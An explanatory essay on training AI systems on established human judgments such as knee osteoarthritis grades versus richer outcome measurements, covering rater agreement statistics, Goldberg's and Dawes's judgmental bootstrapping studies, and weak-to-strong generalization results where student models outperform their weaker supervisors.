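# Training AI on Established Human Judgments or on Richer Measurements

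## Labels, targets and the outcomes they stand for

Supervised learning is the most common way to build an AI system that grades, diagnoses or predicts. Developers collect examples, attach an answer to each, and adjust a model until its outputs come close to those answers. The answers often come from people, such as a pathologist who graded a tissue sample, a radiologist who scored an X-ray, or a paid rater who picked the better of two chatbot replies. A model trained on these answers learns to give the answer a person would have given. But the tissue sample or X-ray may contain more information than the score, and developers can sometimes train on a finer measurement instead, or on what later happened to the patient. Medicine has the longest experience with this choice.

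A radiologist can grade an X-ray of an aging knee from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis, a disease in which cartilage breaks down and the bone around the joint changes. The patient can fill in a questionnaire about how much the knee hurts. Some years later, hospital records will show whether a surgeon replaced the joint. A training set could use the grade, the reported pain or the surgical record as the correct answer for that image.

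The *label* is the answer a developer attaches to each training example. The *target* is the quantity the labels record and the model learns to predict, such as the grade, the pain score, or whether the patient has surgery within some number of years. The *construct* is what the doctor wants to know, for example how diseased the joint is, and a label only approximates it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the "toxicity" of a piece of text as another example of a construct, and adds that more data cannot fix a poorly chosen target.

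The radiologist's grade is a *legacy judgment*, meaning a human rating on an established scale. Developers use these ratings because doctors accept them and archives contain many of them. Pain reports and joint replacements are *outcomes*, meaning things that patients report directly or that later happen to them. A *reference standard* is the measurement researchers score the others against, whether or not it is correct. Under *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, researchers should justify their reference standard and state its known limits. Common use in the clinic counts as one possible justification, but it is a fairly weak one, since a commonly used measurement can still be wrong.

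People choose targets for several reasons at once. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they balanced five criteria: validity (the fit between target and construct), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. When a target proved too hard to predict, a data scientist might swap it for another. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, found a similar pattern in published designs for clinical decision tools. Developers built the tools around the data that health records happened to contain. Some of the tools could not serve the clinical goal, and the papers then justified further work by a different goal.

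### What a grade keeps and what it drops

The 0-to-4 knee scale was created to reduce disagreement among people reading X-rays. *Classifications in Brief*, a review by Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), describes its history. Kellgren had found that observers disagreed widely about X-rays of the hand. In 1957 he and Lawrence published five grades with a set of standard X-rays, so that field surveys and clinical trials could share a reference. In one common wording, grade 0 means no narrowing of the joint space and no bony reaction, grade 1 means doubtful narrowing and possible bone spurs, and grade 2 means definite spurs and possible narrowing. Grade 3 means definite narrowing, and grade 4 means marked narrowing with large spurs and deformed bone ends.

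A scale like this has advantages. A doctor can apply it by eye in seconds, a teacher can pass it on with a few example films, and hospitals in Seoul and Boston can compare their patients. Some insurers require the grade before approving a knee replacement. The scale's coarseness can also help readers agree. Kohn and colleagues cite a comparison in which three readers agreed quite well on the overall grade (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well when they scored narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee separately (0.62 and 0.47).

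Statisticians call such a scale *ordinal*, meaning that its categories have an order. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) point out in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* that the numbers are only names for the categories and that any distance between them is a convention. A model that treats the grades as ordinary numbers assumes that the step from 1 to 2 involves as much disease as the step from 3 to 4, although nothing establishes this.

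Patients with different symptoms and joint damage are commonly given the same grade. One patient with a grade 2 knee might have a clear bone spur, a joint space of normal width and no pain, while another has several spurs, a joint space that has started to close on the inner side, and trouble with stairs. In three population surveys collected in *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (Bedson and Croft, 2008), between 30% and 41% of people with grade 2 knees reported pain, compared with 59% to 64% at grade 3. The grade therefore carries information about pain, but it can't show which people within a grade have pain. The scale also poorly describes patients whose joint space has narrowed without any spurs, because the grades assume that spurs come first.

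### Three meanings of "measuring more"

A *richer target* is one that carries information the legacy judgment leaves out. People use "measuring more" for at least three different projects, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

One project keeps the same construct but measures it on a finer scale. Researchers on the knee and hip cohort CHECK, described in *Comparing Five Major Knee Osteoarthritis Cohort Studies*, recorded Kellgren-Lawrence grades and also used software to measure joint space width, bone spurs and hardening of the bone. To justify the finer scale, they would need to show that repeat measurements of the same joint agree closely and that the added detail reflects something real in the joint. Neither is guaranteed. In *Radiographic evaluation of osteoarthritis of the hip*, two observers measured the narrowest point of one man's hip joint on the same X-ray. One got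 3.2 millimeters and called the hip healthy, while the other got 1.8 and called it diseased. Both had given it a Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 3. The grade was more repeatable than the measurement in millimeters, at least for this hip, even though the measurement looked more precise.

Another kind of project changes the construct, as when one team trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays rather than severity as a radiologist would judge it. Pain and the radiologist's grade are different things, so poor agreement with the grade is weak evidence against such a model. Its developers must show that the questionnaire measures pain well, that the model relies on features of the knee rather than incidental signs of who the patient is or which clinic took the image, and that the decision it will inform depends on pain.

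The remaining project predicts a later event, knee replacement. In *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning*, Musbahi, Hall and colleagues (2026) used the operation as the label in a cohort of 3,026 people, 495 of whom had it. They scored models by the chance that a patient who went on to surgery would rank above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given age, sex, race, body mass index, a pain score and family history scored 0.76. Adding the Kellgren-Lawrence grade raised this to 0.88. A network that read the raw X-ray alongside the clinical data, without the grade, scored 0.85, and 0.79 in a second cohort. The grade, an old five-point judgment, evidently holds a good deal of information about later surgery, and on this test the network did not extract all of it from the X-ray.

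The grade may predict surgery partly because it helps cause it, since surgeons consider the X-ray when they decide whom to operate on, and some insurers require the grade. Evidence for an outcome target therefore has to show who decided the outcome and on what grounds, and include long follow-up and a test on patients from elsewhere. Using a predictor as a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute for the patient's outcome in a trial, requires even more evidence.

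### How researchers measure agreement

Before anyone copies a human judgment, it is worth knowing how far the humans agree with each other. The obvious figure is the percentage of cases on which two raters match, but some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's *kappa* is the usual correction. Vanbelle and colleagues illustrate it with experts who read 33 recordings of fetal heart rate during labor and called each one normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts produced this table:

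| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1: normal** | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| **Expert 1: suspicious** | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| **Expert 1: pathological** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

They agreed on the diagonal, 10 + 7 + 6 = 23 recordings, or 0.697 of the total. For the luck, suppose each expert had handed out verdicts at random but in the same proportions as before. Both would say "normal" with probability 14/33 × 10/33 = 0.129, "suspicious" with probability 13/33 × 11/33 = 0.131, and "pathological" with probability 6/33 × 12/33 = 0.066. Those add up to 0.326. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

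κ = (0.697 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326) = 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, which seems harsh on an ordinal scale, where "normal" and "suspicious" are closer than "normal" and "pathological". *Weighted kappa* gives bigger gaps a larger penalty. With linear weights on three categories, the penalty is 0.5 for a gap of one step and 1 for a gap of two. The ten mismatches in the table are all one step apart, so the average observed penalty is 10 × 0.5 / 33 = 0.152 per recording. Random verdicts would average 0.442, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.152/0.442 = 0.66. Quadratic weights reduce the penalty for a single step to 0.25 and give a kappa of 0.77. Because the same verdicts give 0.55 with plain kappa and 0.77 with quadratic weights, a kappa reported in a paper is hard to interpret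 without knowing the weights.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. In all ten mismatches Expert 2 gave the more serious verdict, so a model trained on Expert 2's verdicts alone would raise more alarms than one trained on Expert 1's. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. In the hip study, two observers gave the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade to 50 of 61 hips (82%), well above the 70% agreement for the heart recordings. Yet their kappa was also 0.55, because most of the hips were healthy and the two would have matched about 60% of the time by chance. Neither the 82% nor the kappa shows that the observers agreed only at the ends of the scale. One observer put nine hips in grades 1 and 2, and the other gave none of those nine the same grade.

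Agreement is better for knees, though it varies. *Contralateral knee osteoarthritis severity relates to magnetic resonance imaging findings* reports kappas of 0.70 to 0.78 for repeat readings, three to nine months apart, in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American cohort whose X-rays many AI developers use. Kohn and colleagues list coefficients from 0.38 to 0.89 across studies comparing different readers. Some of that spread comes from differences in how the grades are worded. Researchers have used five versions, and when two trained readers applied all five to X-rays from 3,071 people, grades from the original version agreed with those from each of the others at a weighted kappa of only about 0.50.

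When two experts grade the same case differently, their grades have to be combined into one label. In the Korean national survey behind *The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, two radiologists graded each knee. If they differed by one grade, the survey kept the higher grade, and if they differed by more, a third radiologist decided. The rule is sensible, but it shifts close calls toward greater severity, and a model trained on the published grades would learn that bias too.

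### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree with each other and all be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the label was either a person's reading of the same image the model saw or was not clearly described. Labels read from an image miss any disease the image does not show. When researchers compared ordinary digital dental X-rays of human cadavers with the tissue under a microscope, readers found 27% of the diseased roots from a single view (a sensitivity of 0.27). With cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, they found 89%.

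Suppose that 100 roots are diseased, that readers of a single X-ray mark 27 of them, and that a model copies the readers perfectly. Kappa between model and readers is 1. Measured against the readers, the model's sensitivity is 100%, but 73 diseased roots go unmarked. Real models copy imperfectly, and Alkhattab and Bokhary note that the size and even the direction of the gap between measured and true sensitivity then depend on whether the model's mistakes coincide with the readers'. In the one pair of figures they give, a commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, and 47.9% against cone-beam CT read by people who did not know the product's answer.

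A similar but smaller study compared Kellgren-Lawrence knee grades with what surgeons saw through a camera inside the joint. The correlation was 0.30 for the standard frontal X-ray and 0.42 for a view with the knee bent. Kohn and colleagues report these correlations but conclude by crediting the same study with "high diagnostic accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the idea behind such figures the label-matching conception of accuracy, in which a model is accurate to the extent that it reproduces its labels. Tal contrasts this with how physicists assess clocks. An ordinary clock takes its rate from an atomic clock, but no atomic clock is perfect, and physicists who checked only whether the two matched would miss any errors the ordinary clock had taken from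 the atomic one. They therefore estimate how far the atomic clock departs from the ideal definition of the second and include that error in their assessment of the ordinary clock. Machine learning has the same problem, called *label inheritance*, when a model takes on its labeler's systematic errors, but developers seldom have an estimate of those errors to include.

Still, the case for copying an established judgment is stronger than these figures may suggest. A surgeon who reads "grade 3" from a model knows roughly what it means. About six in ten such patients report pain, a second reader might well have said 2 or 4, and a frontal X-ray does not show the joint behind the kneecap, where Bedson and Croft put up to 24% of the knee osteoarthritis visible on X-rays. Researchers took decades to learn this, and it mostly applies to a model that gives the same grades. Any radiologist can also check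 the model's answer. A model trained on pain or on later surgery might find damage that the grade misses, which could matter a great deal to the patients concerned. But nobody yet knows which patients it would misjudge, whether it would work as well at another hospital, or what a surgeon should do when its score conflicts with the X-ray. Finding out whether its faults are smaller or larger than the grade's will take studies that need funding, and in the meantime, keeping the grade harms the people whose disease it misses.

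## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

A model trained to copy a person's grades can be more accurate than that person. Psychologists began to find this in the 1960s. They asked people to make predictions from a set of scores, fitted a simple formula to those predictions, and compared the people's and the formula's predictions with the right answers. The formula was often slightly more accurate than the person, even though the psychologists had not used the right answers to build it.

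The explanation depends on the kind of errors the person makes. A radiologist might grade a knee 2 on Monday and give the same X-ray a 3 on Friday. The difference might come from tiredness, or from having just seen a much worse knee. This is *random error*, which changes from one reading to the next and has nothing to do with the image. A radiologist who pays too much attention to bone spurs makes a *systematic error*, and grades knees with spurs too high every time.

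The judge's grade for image x is t(x) + b(x) + e, where t(x) is the correct grade, b(x) is the systematic error and e is the random error, which averages zero. A model that minimizes squared error over many images approaches t(x) + b(x). It learns b(x) because the spurs are visible and go with higher grades, but it can't learn e because nothing in the image predicts it. The model's grades therefore avoid much of the judge's random error but keep the systematic error.

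### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this with data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. About half were diagnosed with psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality. The rest were diagnosed with neurosis, an older term for emotional disturbance without that loss. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that scores people on 11 scales, such as depression and paranoia. Meehl showed the scores to 29 clinical psychologists, who rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He chose a task on which simple formulas should do badly, since clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, not their sum.

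For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that made a weighted sum of the scores come as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The diagnoses played no part in this step. Replacing a judge with such a formula is called *judgmental bootstrapping*, which has no connection with the statistical resampling method of the same name. Goldberg then correlated the ratings and the formulas with the diagnoses:

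| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist (mean of the 29) | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

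Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on, though never by more than 0.07. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the remaining patients, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained these figures with an equation from the *lens model*, a framework in which a judge sees the world only through a set of cues, here the 11 scores. One formula links the cues to the diagnosis and another links them to the judge's ratings. The judge's accuracy depends on how well the two formulas match and on what each leaves out:

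rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between ratings and diagnoses.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of that judge.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge's weights order the patients exactly as the best weights would.
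- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the diagnoses and of the ratings that the formulas miss. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum can't express.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. They add up to 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed (the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people). A model of the psychologist applies its formula with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second part disappears, leaving G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Consistency added about 0.07, and losing the psychologist's valid judgment that did not fit a weighted sum took away about 0.05.

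G can't exceed 1, so no linear model of any psychologist could do better than Rₑ, which was 0.46 with these scores. Perfect consistency raised the typical psychologist's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31. The remaining 0.15, which was most of the shortfall, came from systematically using the wrong weights, and the model used the same weights.

Rₛ, often described as the judge's consistency, also depends on how linear the judge's rule is. A psychologist who applied the same nonlinear rule to every patient would be perfectly consistent and still have an Rₛ below 1. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found such a rule in the same data. The psychologists treated one very high score among the psychotic scales as a stronger sign of psychosis than several moderately high ones. They were right, because under the diagnostic system of the time one strong psychotic symptom was enough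 for a diagnosis of psychosis. Adding this rule and a similar one for the neurotic scales raised the accuracy of a good linear formula from 0.44 to 0.46. Goldberg's models had left out some of the psychologists' skill along with the noise. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could have kept more of the skill, and probably more of the systematic error too.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings removes random error before anyone fits a model. Rₛ rose to 0.89, so a model had less inconsistency left to remove. C rose to 0.13 because random error no longer obscured the psychologists' valid nonlinear judgments. Compared with the average rating, a model of it gains 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 = 0.04 from consistency and loses 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.05 by omitting those nonlinear judgments, so the model scored 0.33 and the average scored 0.35. Averaging also cancels some of the quirks of individual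 judges, and G rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but it can't cancel a mistake that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

### A recorded diagnosis is also a judgment

Goldberg compared the psychologists' judgments with the diagnoses in the clinic's records, which were the opinions of other clinicians. Those clinicians had better information than the 29 psychologists because they relied mainly on the patient's past and present behavior. But Ganzach reports that they also had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients. They did not have the results for 300 patients, and it is not known whether they had them for the other 92. If the clinicians used the scores, a psychologist or a formula could match their diagnosis by interpreting the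 scores the same way, even if that interpretation was wrong.

Goldberg's figures for the separate clinics suggest that this matters. The 300 patients whose diagnosis did not depend on the test came from three clinics. At two of these, with 77 and 42 patients, the model of the typical psychologist was more accurate than the psychologist (0.18 against 0.16, and 0.25 against 0.15). At the third, with 181 patients, the psychologist was more accurate (0.20 against 0.13). When the three clinics are weighted by number of patients, the psychologist was more accurate by about 0.02. At the three clinics where staff had the test results, the model was more accurate each time, by about 0.04 on average.

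Such small differences between a handful of clinics could be due to chance. Still, the model has no advantage among the patients who provide the fairest test, so the most famous demonstration that a model can beat its judge is weaker than the overall figures of 0.31 and 0.28 suggest. It does show that a formula built from one group of clinicians' ratings can come slightly closer to another group's conclusions than the ratings themselves do.

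### Do the judge's weights matter?

In 1972, Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, withdrew his explanation of why bootstrapping works. He had argued a year earlier that judges follow sound principles unreliably and that a model extracts those principles. He wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). If the judge's principles were responsible, a formula with the judge's weights should beat one with arbitrary weights. To test this, Dawes had a research assistant generate 10,000 formulas with random weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each score in advance, so that a high schizophrenia score, for instance, always counted toward psychosis.

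Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives results for five tasks. The numbers are correlations with the correct answer, and the last column is for a formula fitted to the correct answers for some cases and tested on others.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
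| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On Goldberg's task, predictions using the weights of 29 clinical psychologists had a correlation with the correct answers only 0.01 higher than predictions using random weights, and adding up the scores did better than either. The judges' weights clearly helped only on the ellipse task, where people were told the right answer after every attempt.

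Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same scores tend to put people in nearly the same order. Suppose X and Y are unrelated scores on a common scale, and the right formula is X + 2Y but a judge uses 2X + Y. The two sums have a covariance of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.80 even though the judge has the weights backwards. If X and Y tend to rise together, as test scores often do, the correlation is higher.

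Equal weights beat random ones for the same reason that the average of 29 psychologists' judgments beat the typical psychologist. A combination of informative predictors is more accurate than the average predictor in it. If two unrelated scores each correlate at 0.30 with an outcome, their sum correlates at 0.60/√2 = 0.42.

Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which variables to look at and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but poor at combining them. That seems right for a dozen test scores. It is less helpful for an X-ray, because a single pixel doesn't raise or lower the prediction in a consistent way that an expert could specify. A developer working from raw images still needs labels of some kind.

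*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used records of 847 candidates for management jobs to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of the choice of weights. Assessors had rated each candidate on seven qualities and then given an overall rating. In three samples, the overall ratings correlated at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Combining the seven ratings with random weights that stayed the same for every candidate gave average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. Drawing new random weights for each candidate lowered the averages to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In two of the three samples, the assessors were about as accurate as someone who changed the weights at random from one candidate to the next.

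### Where models of judges succeed and fail

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of 52 tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann counted 42 tasks in which the model was more accurate than the judge, although in several of these the gain rounds to zero. The average gain in accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. When they corrected for measurement error in a smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23 and experts benefited more than novices, so it remains unclear which group benefits more.

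Across 14 medical tasks, models were on average no more accurate than the judges, with a gain before correction of 0.00 (interval −0.10 to 0.12). Psychology had the largest gain, at 0.14, but nearly all of it came from one study in which eight students predicted other people's test scores. The largest losses came in estimating IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test, where models did worse than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19. Models of weather forecasters did as well as the forecasters on temperature and rain, presumably because the forecasters were already consistent.

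Some models do worse than the judge because they are badly built. In a bankruptcy study that Dawes describes, 77% of 43 loan officers were better than their own models at predicting which firms would fail. When Goldberg rescaled financial ratios that had a few extreme values and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the models beat the loan officers.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a larger review, covers 259 task settings, many of them laboratory exercises. Judges averaged 0.55 and their models 0.64. Models had the biggest advantage when the outcome was predictable from the cues and the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. The advantage was smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Radiologists and pathologists have to find the cues themselves, so we should probably not expect a large gain of this kind from an AI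 system that copies their grades. The effect also appears elsewhere, for example in a model of bail judges and in strong language models trained on the labels of weaker ones.

### Agreement with experts when there are no outcomes

A developer without outcome data can calculate only one term on the right-hand side of the lens model equation, Rₛ, which measures how closely the model fits the judge. Goldberg found no relationship between Rₛ and the psychologists' accuracy. Agreement with the whole panel was somewhat more useful for predicting how accurate a psychologist's model would be. Models of psychologists whose ratings were close to the panel's average had about average accuracy, while models of the dissenters were either much better or much worse. Choosing a judge by agreement with the panel would therefore exclude the best models as well as the worst.

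The model that agrees most with the expert can also be the least accurate. An exact copy of the typical psychologist, random errors included, would agree with the psychologist perfectly and have an accuracy of 0.28. The linear model agreed at 0.77 and had an accuracy of 0.31. The best formula fitted to the diagnoses would agree at G × Rₛ = 0.68 × 0.77 = 0.52 and had an accuracy of 0.46. Low agreement doesn't show that a model is accurate, though, because a useless formula would also agree poorly with the psychologist.

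A developer without outcome data can still reduce random error by having several experts rate each training case and training the model on their average rating. In Goldberg's data, accuracy was 0.28 for one psychologist and 0.33 for a model trained this way. Once the model was trained, no psychologist had to read a new patient's scores. Using the average rating of all 29 psychologists would have given 0.35, but all of them would have had to rate every patient.

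A model of experts' judgments does not correct errors that the experts share. Dawes describes a study in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they had lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a model of those ratings did no better. But a formula fitted to the survival times, using the features that the pathologists had recorded, predicted survival. Researchers needed the survival times to discover that the pathologists had recorded useful information but combined it badly.

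## Which labeling errors a model learns and which it drops

A model trained on a doctor's ratings keeps the doctor's systematic errors and drops most of the random ones. But a modern neural network can drop some systematic errors too, because it copies only the errors it can learn from its inputs and training examples. Two networks trained on the same flawed labels can therefore end up with different flaws.

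### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model, the *supervisor*, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then took a much larger model, the *student*, which had already learned from a vast amount of text, and *fine-tuned* it on those labels, meaning that they continued its training on the new task. The students were consistently more accurate than their supervisors, which the team called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

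To measure it, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers and treated the resulting accuracy as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that reaches its ceiling, which is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was an early image classifier called AlexNet, which identified 56.6% of the images correctly. A newer network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3 = 0.42. Another network was less accurate when trained on AlexNet's labels, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR of 0.58 because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

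The results for language models varied a lot by task:

| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

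The last task is the closest to how companies train chatbots: they build a *reward model* that predicts human preferences, then use its scores to train another model. Burns and colleagues did not establish why students did so poorly on this task. The "correct" answers were also human judgments, so any errors the raters made counted as correct, and a PGR of 10% means that the student recovered a tenth of the missing agreement with the raters.

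The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and they often agreed with the supervisor noticeably more than the supervisor agreed with the correct labels. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the examples. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that peak.

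Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, produced a bigger improvement. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made the smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their answers were less reliable.

### How a student filters errors

Suppose the true severity of a knee depends only on how far the joint space has narrowed. A doctor grades knees on a 100-point scale and makes two systematic errors, giving higher grades to heavier patients and to images from one brand of X-ray machine. The weight error is typically 3 points and the machine error 4 points (both root mean squares). If weight, machine and narrowing are unrelated, the squared errors add, and the doctor's mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25.

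A student model trained on a very large number of the doctor's grades predicts each grade from a weighted sum of the features available to it.

| Features available to the student | Errors it copies | Its mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, weight and machine | Both | 25 |
| Narrowing and machine | Machine | 16 |
| Narrowing and weight | Weight | 9 |
| Narrowing only | Neither | 0 |

A student without information about the machine can't predict the machine error. The error then acts as noise in the student's training and averages out over many knees, even though the doctor makes it every time. The student learns the part of the labeling error that it can represent and drops the rest.

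The student that knows narrowing and weight disagrees with the doctor's grades by a mean square of 16, because it is missing the machine error. This disagreement is called the *misfit*. The student is also better than the doctor by exactly 25 − 9 = 16. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

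The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and mean squared error as the squared distance between points. Training on the supervisor's labels finds the point nearest to the supervisor among those the student can reach. If the reachable points form a convex set that includes the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

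The result assumes that error means squared error, that the student can represent the truth, that training finds the best possible fit to the labels over the whole population, and that the set of functions available to the student is convex, so the average of any two is also available. Convexity holds when developers freeze a network and train only a final linear layer, but it generally fails when they train all the weights, as in most fine-tuning. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for a student that can only approximate the truth and learns from a limited sample. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to the loss functions used for classification, again for convex sets. For non-convex sets, they analyze mixtures of several student models, with an extra error term that shrinks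 to zero as the number of models grows.

When Charikar and colleagues trained students to predict properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit but not equal to it. On one dataset, all eight students had a larger error than the simple inequality allows. For instance, one student's error was 1.07, while the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90. The student with the smallest value of that difference was the most accurate of the eight, but calculating the difference requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without some correct labels.

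Misfit also doesn't show whether the student or its teacher is right. When the researchers swapped the roles and trained the poorer model on the better model's labels, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost.

### The most accurate labeler may not be the best teacher

A second hypothetical doctor makes only one mistake, a weight error of 4 points, which gives a mean squared error of 16, compared with the first doctor's 25. But a student model whose inputs are narrowing and weight would inherit all 16 from the second doctor and only 9 from the first, so it would learn better from the first doctor even though that doctor is less accurate.

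*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students that learn linearly. If a student finds the closest fit it can represent, its error is A, the part of the truth it can't represent, plus the part of the supervisor's error it inherits. The student has a lower error than its supervisor only if the error it filters out is larger than A. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in whether the student can represent the larger component of that error. The student's error is 6 when it can represent that component, and therefore inherits it, and 3 when it can't.

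A developer would like to know which situation applies before choosing a labeler. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data can't always settle it, however much of it there is. They construct two worlds that look identical to the developer. Every case has three unrelated yes-or-no features, and the student can use only the first two. The correct answer depends on the first and third features, but in opposite directions in the two worlds, so that whatever raises it in World A lowers it in World B. Two supervisors give the same labels in both worlds, and the students trained on those labels are therefore the same as well. Their squared errors follow from the construction:

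| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In World A, a student trained on supervisor 1's labels is worse than supervisor 1, while a student trained on supervisor 2's labels is better than supervisor 2. In World B, the reverse is true. The best mixture of their labels weights supervisor 1 at 5/8 in World A and 3/8 in World B. Without correct labels, any method of predicting whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

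Both supervisors also raise their answers in response to the second feature, which is unrelated to the truth in either world. Comparing the supervisors can't expose this mistake because they both make it. The same holds for any mistake shared by a group of raters, because if the truth changed by some amount and every rater's error changed by the opposite amount, the ratings would stay the same.

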